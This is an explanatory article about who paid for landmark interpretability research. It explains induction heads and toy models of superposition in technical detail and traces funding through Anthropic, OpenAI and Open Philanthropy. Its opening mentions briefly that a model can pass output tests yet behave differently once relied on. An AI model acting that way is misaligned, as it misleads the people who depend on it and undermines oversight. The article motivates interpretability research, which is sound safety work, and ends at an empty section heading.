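# Who paid for the landmark results of neural network interpretability

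## How to find out who paid for a research result

Interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to work out what happens inside a neural network. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of numbers, and nobody writes down what those numbers compute. In mechanistic interpretability, the best-known branch of the field, researchers examine the internal computation directly and intervene on it. Some just want to know how a complicated thing works. Many come to it from AI safety, because a model can pass every test of its outputs and still behave differently once people rely on it.

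AI companies, charitable foundations, universities and the researchers themselves have all helped pay for the salaries and computing time that interpretability research requires, but the papers often omit who paid for what.

### A few technical terms

Most of the famous results concern the transformer, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. These lists make up the residual stream. Every layer of the network reads the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. Two kinds of component do the reading and writing. An attention head moves information between positions in the text: for each position it works out how much weight to give the others, then writes a weighted mixture of what it found there. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position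 on its own. If h is the stream as it enters a layer, the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ to the next layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) Since every component only adds, the stream at any depth equals the original input plus the sum of everything the components have written so far, and a researcher can ask what one single head contributed.

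Activations are the numbers a network computes at a given layer while it processes an input. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. The further the activations reach in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, also requires that intervening on the feature change the model's behaviour in the matching way. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together perform an identifiable computation, such as a few attention heads that detect a repeated phrase and continue it.

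### Eight results, and why these

In their history of the field Barez and colleagues go back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread a concept over many units. They then pass through image models and studies of grammar in language models to the "Circuits" programme of 2020, in which Chris Olah and others treated an image network as a set of features joined by understandable algorithms. Researchers later carried the approach over to language models, and here four results appear:

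- induction heads, attention heads that let a model continue a pattern it has already met in the same text;
- the circuit for indirect-object identification, with which a small language model works out who is on the receiving end in a sentence;
- the reverse-engineering of modular addition (clock arithmetic) in a toy network;
- sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large number of separate features and which by mid-2024 worked on models with billions of parameters.

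Four more results are important elsewhere in the same survey. Superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions, is one of the survey's four core hypotheses, and a study of toy models supported it. One section covers both activation steering (adding a direction to a model's activations to change what it does) and representation engineering (reading and controlling concepts through such directions). Attribution graphs, which trace the features behind a particular answer, represent one of the two main lines of circuit research.

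Other work could have made this list, such as the probing studies of 2016 to 2019, which tested what linguistic information a layer's activations contain, or the pictures of image-network filters that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014. A list built around probing would probably include more university work, since the method developed among computational linguists. All eight results here are successes, and the list leaves out grants that led nowhere, so it is evidence of who paid for famous work but not of which funder gets the most for its money.

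### Four kinds of money

A lab budget is money that an AI company spends on its own staff and computing. The money may have come from investors, but they expect a return, so the company counts as the funder. A philanthropic grant is money that a foundation, fund or donor gives to an organisation or person without expecting a return. Academic funds are university salaries, studentships and public research grants. The fourth kind is the researcher's own means, which includes savings and evenings worked after a day job.

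An independent researcher is someone who did the work without being employed to do it. Plenty of independent researchers live on grants, so the term doesn't mean that nobody paid for the work.

University funding can also be hard to separate from philanthropic funding. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), a charitable fund's list of payments, includes $41,869 to an anonymous student for the third and fourth years of a PhD in machine learning. Any paper the student published in those years would probably give a university affiliation, even though a donor was paying for at least part of the PhD. Such money counts as philanthropic even when it passes through the university's accounts, though the route is worth noting.

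### The philanthropic payers

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, is by far the largest donor. All eight results date from before the change, so the old name is the useful one when looking for their funding. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has worked on AI safety since 2015 and has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give over $4 billion across all causes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors in the field, counts 226 public grants for AI safety in 2025, worth about $400 million.

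The Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026, made small grants. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each. Many went to individuals and to projects that had barely started. Its managers mostly did research or ran organisations and chose grants on the side, as one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

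The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019, mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of evaluators estimates how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant organisation, and the funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) reports a panel of twelve and an expected payout of $34.92 million.

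The FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and closed when the exchange collapsed that November.

MATS is a training programme, not a foundation. It places newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors for some months, and participants receive a stipend. MATS depends largely on grants, so its support is indirectly philanthropic money.

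### From the paper to the payer

The search starts with the affiliations on a paper's first page. If every author worked at one company and the company published the result itself, the company almost certainly paid for it. Mixed affiliations are harder to interpret, because an affiliation shows where an author was based, often at publication rather than during the work, and not who paid. Authors change jobs, and some hold two posts at once. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists one author under both MIT and Anthropic, and the title page doesn't show which of the two, if either, paid for that author's share of the work. An affiliation of "independent" is even less informative.

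Acknowledgments come next, and they are the best evidence because authors name a funder there in their own words. An acknowledged grant or stipend establishes who funded the person who received it, but thanks for comments on a draft or a desk in somebody's office do not. A missing acknowledgment proves very little, because preprints and posts on company websites often carry no funding statement, and the paper on indirect-object identification names no funder.

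Some papers also have a contribution statement, which lists what each author did. It doesn't cover funding, but it shows who did most of the work. If one author ran the experiments and six others gave advice, whoever paid that one author bore most of the cost, regardless of the other six authors' affiliations. The order of the names is a poor substitute for a contribution statement, because conventions differ and authors sometimes share first place.

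One can then search for the names in grant databases. Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have all published lists of recipients, with the amount and usually the purpose of each grant. A match of person, topic and date can point to a payer whom the authors never mention. The lists are incomplete, because some recipients are anonymous and some grants are private. The compiler of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* does not know how much Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in private grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes recommendations, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* warns that some of these may never become grants.

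Entries also change, and a later version may omit a lead that an earlier one contained. An early copy of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* gives an award date of April 2022 and a total of $14,459,002. Its list of professors includes four people with no institution: Monte MacDiarmind, Kevin Wang, Gabriel Recchia and James Payor. A later version gives a total of $15,700,072, with a note that the amount changed in March 2024, and no longer lists the four. "Kevin Wang" matches the name of a co-author of one of the eight landmark papers, and "Monte MacDiarmind" is one letter away from the name of a co-author of another. The early copy describes no project for either of them, so they may or may not be the same people.

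The last step is to compare the date of the grant with the date of the research, which may have been finished months before publication. A grant that arrives after the work is finished cannot have paid for it, unless the funder says that it is repaying past costs. Open Philanthropy's grant to Neel Nanda, for example, came too late for his work on modular addition. Similarly, the April 2022 awards could not have paid for work completed by March of that year, even if the paper came out in the summer. If a grant did arrive in time, the dates show only that it could have paid for the work.

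This method doesn't work for general support, which an organisation can spend on anything it does. For example, in the same May 2021 round as the PhD student's money, EA Funds lists $60,000 of general-purpose support for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, paid through a second charity. If an institute has three donors of this sort and publishes ten papers, no donor's money went to a particular paper, and there is no way to divide it among the papers afterwards. One can write that a donor helped keep the institute running while it did the work, but there is no basis for writing that the donor funded any one of the papers.

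### Direct payment and upstream support

Even a well-documented payer may not have paid for everything a result depended on. Direct payment covers the researchers' salaries, stipends or computing while they were producing the result. Upstream support is the earlier training, mentorship, tools or released models that the result relied on and someone else paid for.

Chris Olah's career shows why the direct payer for a result needs to be kept separate from whoever funded the researcher's earlier work. According to Wiblin (2021), *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah received a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, a scholarship for young people who skip university, in 2012. He then spent four years at Google Brain, led the interpretability team at OpenAI until December 2020, and helped to start Anthropic. At Google, he helped to build tools for visualising the inside of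 networks when the subject was not very popular (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic is the direct payer for his research there, but the fellowship, Google and OpenAI supported him while he learned how to do it.

Released models are a second common form of upstream support. A researcher who studies the internals of GPT-2, an early language model that anyone can download, relies on a training run that OpenAI paid for. A project can also have both direct and upstream support. In one call for proposals, Open Philanthropy's Beckstead and Bergal pointed applicants to GPT-2 and offered to cover fees for access to OpenAI's larger models. A philanthropic grant would have paid those fees directly, but OpenAI would still have provided upstream support by training the models.

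Upstream support can be traced back indefinitely, even to whoever paid for each author's schooling. It is worth recording where a result clearly depended on it, but a report should never claim that the earlier payer funded the result.

### Three grades of evidence

Funding attributions fall into three grades, according to the evidence for them. An attribution is *stated* when the authors name the funder and *inferred* when affiliations and grant records point to one. If neither kind of evidence settles who paid, the funding is *not established*.

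The grade describes the kind of evidence, which is not quite the same as the degree of confidence. A paper by a company's own staff is often graded only "inferred", because companies seldom state that they funded their own work, though hardly anyone would doubt who paid. An inference from a similar name in a grant database is far weaker, and the reasons for it need to be given. One paper can also get different grades for different people, such as when it states a student's grant but gives no evidence of funding for the independent researcher who worked with them. "Not established" does not mean that the authors paid for the work themselves, which would also need evidence.

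### Money from one place, agenda from another

A paper can follow a company's research programme without being funded by that company, so its ideas don't reliably show who paid for it. For example, Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for proposals included interpretability as one of four research directions. Beckstead and Bergal offered up to $1 million per project over at most two years, and anyone could apply, whether from a university, from a company or alone.

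Chris Olah, rather than the foundation's staff, wrote the text on that direction, as Bergal and Beckstead (2021) state when they introduce it in *Interpretability*. Olah was at Anthropic by then. He asked for research towards the ability to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. He preferred a rigorous account of one narrow part of a model to a loose account of the whole. He wanted methods that did not presuppose what they would find and that could plausibly reach a complete understanding with enough human effort. He acknowledged that this goal was far off, since the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters, many orders of magnitude fewer than the language models of the day.

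Olah's questions included whether one can "unfold" a network whose neurons each respond to several unrelated things, and what changes inside a model when it suddenly becomes better at a task. Anthropic's own researchers published on both subjects in 2022. Olah was probably describing problems he was already thinking about, and nothing in the call suggests that Open Philanthropy paid for Anthropic's work on them.

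Olah, an Anthropic employee, wrote the research agenda, and Open Philanthropy funded mostly academic researchers to pursue it. The interpretability recipients in the early copy of Open Philanthropy's record include David Bau at Northeastern University, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto, along with the two individuals who no longer appear in the later copy. If one of them then published a paper on circuits exactly as Olah had asked, the money would have come from a foundation through a university, and the agenda would not be evidence that Anthropic had paid for any of the work.

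## Induction heads

An induction head continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head makes B a more likely next token. Researchers at Anthropic described these heads in very small transformers in 2021, and in 2022 they argued that heads of the same kind might account for most of what large language models pick up from the text in their context. Induction heads are now a standard example, and Barez and colleagues use them as a case study in three chapters of their survey.

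### How two heads continue a pattern

Anthropic's researchers often tested their models on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, which repeats the family name Dursley. Their models process "The Dursleys" as the four tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys". When a model reaches the second "urs", the text so far fits the pattern A B … A, where "urs" is A and "leys" is B.

Continuing the pattern takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier one, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the token just before it and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. The position of the first "leys" then holds information about "urs" as well as its own token. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token, the second "urs", with the previous-token information at all earlier positions. The match is at "leys", so the head attends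 there and copies "leys" to the current position in a form that raises its probability as the next token.

A single layer can't do this, because in the first layer each position holds only its own token and its place in the text. A head could use the second "urs" to find the first one, but nothing stored at "leys" would show that "urs" came before it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made the mechanism visible by splitting each head's computation into two parts. They worked with transformers of at most two layers and no MLPs. Let x(i) be the residual stream at position i. The head first computes a score for every earlier position j:

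score(i, j) = x(i)ᵀ · QK · x(j)

Here QK is the product of the head's "query" and "key" matrices. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights a(i, j) that add up to 1, and the head writes

output(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · OV · x(j)

where OV is the product of its "output" and "value" matrices. QK determines where the head takes information from, and OV determines what it writes as a result. Nobody would run a model this way, because multiplying the matrices out makes the computation much slower, but the results are the same and one can study each part alone.

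In a model with one layer, x(j) is E · t(j), the embedding of the token at position j. Multiplying QK by the embedding turns it into a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, each showing how strongly one token attends to another. OV expands into a second table, which shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. Elhage and colleagues read patterns such as "keep … in mind" directly from these tables. They also found mistakes caused by splitting the head's behavior into two tables. If one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay", because the two tables can't coordinate "in" with "mind".

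With two layers, the previous-token head has already changed the stream by the time the induction head reads it. Leaving out what other heads add, the stream at position j is now

x(j) = E · t(j) + OV₁ · E · t(j−1)

where OV₁ belongs to the previous-token head. Putting this into the score of the induction head, whose own matrix is QK₂, gives several terms, and one of them is

t(i)ᵀ · (Eᵀ · QK₂ · OV₁ · E) · t(j−1)

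The product in brackets is again a token-by-token table, but it compares the current token with the token *before* position j. If its large entries lie on the diagonal, where each token is paired with itself, the attention score is high when t(j−1) and t(i) are the same. The head then attends to position j, and its OV matrix raises the output score of t(j), the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head alters the keys that the later head uses.

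If this account is right, the heads should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues gave the model a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the model could not have relied on which words usually follow which in English.

A second check used eigenvalues, which tend to be positive in a matrix that copies and about evenly split between positive and negative in a random one. All the induction heads in the model scored strongly positive for both matching and copying. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is rough, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

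The researchers later corrected one diagram because a bug in their software had hidden some of the connections between heads. The corrected diagram still showed the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism is therefore the simplest version of what trained models do.

### The larger claim about in-context learning

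In-context learning is a model's ability to make better predictions as it reads more of a text, without any change to its parameters. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models.

Their in-context learning score was the model's loss on the 500th token of a text minus its loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A gap of 0.4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

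Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. Some had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They could not feasibly work out the mechanism from the matrices in models with MLPs, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's score.

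In models with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared abruptly. The gap was below 0.15 nats after about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss had a visible bump. The ordinary one-layer model, which cannot form induction heads, never developed much in-context learning.

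Predictions for single tokens also changed as expected. After the transition, the models were better at completing "Dursleys". They were worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so the group also intervened. In one experiment they changed the architecture so that each key could mix in the key from the position before:

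new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j−1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. This gives a single layer the information that a previous-token head would otherwise have to supply. One-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, one might have expected only part of the improvement to shift.

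Another experiment in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" removed attention heads from trained models more than 50,000 times and measured how much in-context learning declined. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. This is the best evidence in the paper, and it is strongest for these models because heads are the only components that can contribute. In models with MLPs, in-context learning can also come from heads and MLPs working together, so removing a head doesn't cleanly measure its importance.

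The group ran no removal experiments on the largest models. It had only about 15 snapshots of each training run, too few to time the two changes precisely. The models may be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time, and large models have many more heads to build such mechanisms from. The constant score may also be misleading. Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, so later predictions may need new mechanisms to keep the same lead over them. Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones.

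"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy. One matches words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another, on an invented task of sorting word pairs into four categories, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the correct category. Both also behave as induction heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. These few selected heads make it more plausible that induction heads provide most of a model's in-context learning, but they can't show how much such heads provide.

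In a February 2023 note on the first paper, Olah reported that a number of researchers had reproduced its general results. Researchers also found induction heads in the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. To study why the heads form so suddenly, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, held chosen activations fixed throughout training to see which parts of the mechanism had to form before the others. They identified three smaller circuits that interact to produce an induction head, which also helped explain why the timing of the transition depends on the training data. These findings don't settle how much induction heads matter in the largest models.

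### The direct payer

Both papers list Anthropic as the only affiliation for every author, 25 on the first and 26 on the second. Quanta Magazine (2022) also described the two studies as the work of researchers from the company.

Elhage and colleagues thank many people for comments and support in their acknowledgments but name no funder. According to the contribution statement, Olah discovered induction heads, drafted the article and led the project. He and Neel Nanda analysed the toy models, and Nelson Elhage trained the attention-only ones and wrote the main software for examining activations. Most of Anthropic's technical staff contributed to the training infrastructure, and two of them, Tom Henighan and Nova DasSarma, managed the computing cluster.

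The models in the first paper were tiny, but the ideas also drew on experiments with large ones, so the work cost more than a few salaries and some cheap training runs. The people, software and machines involved all suggest that Anthropic paid for it from its own budget.

### Whose money Anthropic was spending

Anthropic had no well-known product in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected to focus on research for the time being. The budget therefore almost certainly came from investors rather than customers. Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, $124 million led by Jaan Tallinn, on 28 May 2021. The other named investors were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Anthropic planned to spend the money on computationally intensive research into large AI systems that are "steerable,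 interpretable, and robust".

Tallinn and Moskovitz were also two of the largest donors to AI safety, Tallinn mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, so their share of the $124 million is unknown. It listed Moskovitz under his own name and did not list Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures among the investors.

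The dates are reasonably consistent with Anthropic's first funding round having paid for both papers. The first paper came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced the round in May 2021, and the second came out in March 2022. But Elhage and colleagues write that their framework grew out of a year of conversations and experiments, so some of the work probably began before the announcement. Anthropic's second round, which the company says Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX led, came about a year after the first, too late for either paper.

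Unlike a donor, an investor gets shares, which may rise in value. Tallinn has been both a donor to and an investor in Faculty AI, a London firm. Fortune (2020) reported that he donated 350 units of the cryptocurrency Ether to the firm, which he had previously backed, for a programme on problems such as algorithmic bias and data privacy. At Anthropic he was an investor, as a charity that bought shares there would be.

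Some people would still reasonably call the first round philanthropic capital. Amodei welcomed investors who supported the company's mission. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He also believes that Anthropic's founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. On that account, the investors backed a company that put research first. Tallinn doesn't seem to judge his investments by their price alone. According to the headline of Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, from April 2023, he thought he had failed.

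But a plan to donate future profits is not yet a donation. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, and Tallinn has said this limits how much he can give. Once he sells his shares and gives the money away, those gifts will count as philanthropy. Counting the original investment too would count the same money twice.

The investment also helped build a company that develops advanced AI, which some people concerned about safety did not want. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. He did not want to signal approval of its plans, get involved in work he thought might increase the danger, or acquire a financial interest that could bias his judgement.

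People also disagree about how much difference the safety donors made. Tallinn thinks the founders could have raised as much elsewhere, perhaps at a better valuation, though he allows that sympathetic investors may have helped with early recruitment. One critic has argued that the company would have found it harder to get started without him and Moskovitz. If Tallinn is right, ordinary venture capital would probably have funded the research on induction heads.

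"Mission-driven investment" fairly describes the motive, but the investors still bought an asset, and Anthropic's management decided how to spend the money. Anthropic paid for the work on induction heads from its lab budget.

### What came from OpenAI

Olah brought a research programme with him to Anthropic. The Circuits work of 2020 dates from his time at OpenAI, and Anthropic's funding announcement lists "Circuit-Based Interpretability" among its team's earlier research.

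The Circuits researchers had tried to reverse-engineer InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and Elhage and colleagues set out to do something similar for language models. They had to rethink the methods substantially, because image networks of that kind have nothing much like an attention head. OpenAI's support for the Circuits work therefore contributed to the general approach, but the analysis that revealed induction heads was new.

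Some of the earlier work came from outside OpenAI. Elhage and colleagues say that most of their mathematical observations were not new in themselves, and that Dong and others had already derived the same way of breaking a transformer into paths. A LessWrong user called Nostalgebraist had also used the residual stream's additive structure to read a model's provisional prediction at each layer.

Some of OpenAI's money was philanthropic. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $30 million, paid at $10 million a year for three years, and Good Ventures gives the same terms. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a seat on OpenAI's board for its own executive director, Holden Karnofsky. He and one other board member would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance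 work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the research its money would fund.

The grant helped pay for OpenAI as a whole from 2017 until about 2020, so it may have overlapped with the beginning of the Circuits work. But because it was general support, one can't say that it funded that work. Open Philanthropy's account of the grant never mentions interpretability, and OpenAI had significant income from other sources. A connection might have been easier to establish if the foundation had agreed to a grant for safety research alone.

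The foundation also disclosed that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and one of the foundation's technical advisers, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The siblings later led Anthropic. These ties are relevant to how independent the grant decision was, but they are not evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for the later research on induction heads.

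### The attribution

Anthropic paid for both papers directly from its own budget, as *inferred* from the affiliations and a contribution statement. An unknown part of that budget came from safety donors, but they provided it as investors, so it does not count as a philanthropic grant. OpenAI supported the papers indirectly through the earlier Circuits work, as *inferred* from Olah's position at OpenAI and the dates. Whether any of Open Philanthropy's $30 million reached the Circuits work is *not established*.

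## Toy models of superposition

Researchers could study induction heads because each one does something recognisable. Individual neurons are often harder to understand. A neuron is one unit of a layer, such as an MLP layer, and its activation is a single number. In InceptionV1, the image network from the Circuits work, some neurons respond only to curves. Researchers call neurons that respond to a single feature monosemantic. Other neurons in InceptionV1 are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Monosemantic neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

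Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network part by part. If a neuron is active for both cats and cars, its activation doesn't show which of the two is in the picture, and the weights that connect it to other neurons have no clear meaning.

Superposition is one explanation for why a neuron responds to many features. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network could therefore hold far more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Each neuron would then take part in many of these directions and respond to many features. The drawback is interference, where one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. If most features are rare, few of them are active together and the interference does little harm.

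Olah and his colleagues proposed in 2020, while he was at OpenAI, that neural networks use superposition. When Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of it in a neural network, so they built networks small enough to provide one.

### A network with known features

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so nobody can check directly whether the model stores more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues got around this by making up the data. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. A feature is absent (its number is 0) with probability S, the sparsity. Otherwise its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the n numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original list:

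h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stands for feature i in the smaller space. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of adjustable constants called biases, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Real features also differ in how much they help. A detector for floppy ears, for example, is very useful to a network that has to tell dog breeds apart.

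Without the ReLU, superposition never pays. Adapting earlier work by Saxe and others on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues reduce the loss of the linear version to two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term falls as the network represents more features, each with a direction of length 1. The second term, interference, grows when the directions are not at right angles. The linear network does best by keeping only the m most important features.

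The ReLU removes some of the interference between features. Suppose that only feature i is present, with the value 1. The output for another feature j is then ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ). If the two directions point away from each other, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes it. A negative bias can also cancel a small positive dot product. Interference raises the loss again when several features are present at once, but this happens less often as S rises.

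Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the five most important, as the linear version did. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, first by letting the less important ones share dimensions and eventually by putting all of them in superposition. Networks with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved similarly.

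### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues gave five features of differing importance to a network with two hidden dimensions, so the features' directions could be drawn on paper. When all the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, in a pentagon.

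The pentagon is regular if all five features are equally important and each is present 5% of the time. Each direction is then 72° from its two neighbours and 144° from the other two. If the directions have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength, the network computes

WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

before adding the bias. The ReLU deletes the two negative numbers. The neighbours keep a false reading of 0.31, which the trained network reduces with a slight negative bias, making its directions a little longer to compensate.

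The result is much worse if the first and third features are both present at full strength, because the first then comes out as 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 instead of 1. But when each feature is present 5% of the time, only about 2% of inputs contain two or more features, so the network seldom makes this error.

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of a feature, meaning the share of a dimension that it gets, as

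Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how many features, including itself, share its direction. For the regular pentagon this gives

Dᵢ = 1 / (1 + 2 cos² 72° + 2 cos² 144°) = 1 / (1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5

The five features therefore use 5 × 2/5 = 2 dimensions, the number the network has. A feature in an opposite pair has a dimensionality of 1/2, a feature with its own dimension has 1, and a dropped feature has 0.

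Fractions like these also appeared in a larger network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, the dimensionalities clustered at 3/4 (four features arranged as a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle) and 3/8 (a square antiprism, which is a cube with one face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges spread out over a sphere. The toy network has a similar problem because it has to limit interference between its feature directions.

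### Where superposition begins

To see when a network starts to use superposition, Elhage and colleagues reduced the problem to two features and one dimension. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. Without the bias, one can work out the average losses by hand:

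- keeping only the first feature costs I · p/3, because the average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3;
- keeping only the second costs p/3, for the same reason;
- storing both costs (1 + I) · p²/6, because errors occur only when both are present. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, and the average square of that is 1/6.

Storing both therefore beats dropping the second feature when p is less than 2I/(1 + I). If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, it is worth storing only when features are present less than about 18% of the time. At the threshold, the better arrangement jumps from not storing the second feature at all to giving it a direction of full length. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, meaning only that it is discontinuous. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of importance and sparsity, and these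 showed a similar jump.

The pentagon can change just as abruptly. When one of its five features becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the network drops it and arranges the other four as two opposite pairs, which is now the better solution.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the two-feature case exactly, again without the bias. He found a phase change at some of the boundaries between the best solutions, but at others the solutions change smoothly into one another, which explains a blurry region in the original diagram. He also found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had not considered, in which both features point the same way. It appears when both are important and often present.

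### From toy networks to real ones

These experiments show that a network can learn superposition through ordinary training and compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to calculate the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method needs two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. When inputs were sparse enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons, though with some errors. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were monosemantic and others in the same layer were polysemantic, as in real networks.

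Large models may not do the same thing. The researchers chose the sparsity and importance of the toy features, and in most experiments the features were independent. Nobody knew how sparse or important the features in a language model were. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of neuron types to carry over to real models. They were much less sure about the geometry, parts of which struck them as "too elegant to be true".

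The main evidence about real models in "Toy Models of Superposition" is that the toy results fit earlier observations. In InceptionV1, for instance, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth. Later layers detect more specific features, which are presumably rarer, and rarer features should lead to more superposition. This evidence is reasonable but fairly weak, because the observations came before the toy models and other explanations might fit them equally well.

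Follow-up work also showed that the results depend on details of the set-up. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, repeated many of the experiments and found that the phase diagrams look quite different with activation functions other than the ReLU. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer obtained monosemantic neurons by changing how they initialised and trained some toy networks, in some cases apparently without making the networks perform worse. A polysemantic neuron therefore doesn't always mean that the network lacked capacity.

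A stricter test addressed an assumption behind superposition, that features are directions. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote "Toy Models of Superposition", and others had trained a transformer on moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from its activations, but only with a nonlinear method, which suggested that the model did not store the board as directions. Olah predicted that it did, but with different features. Neel Nanda then found that the model represents whether a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, and that these features are directions. The prediction could easily have failed, so its success is some evidence for the assumption about directions, though not for superposition itself.

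### Older academic sources

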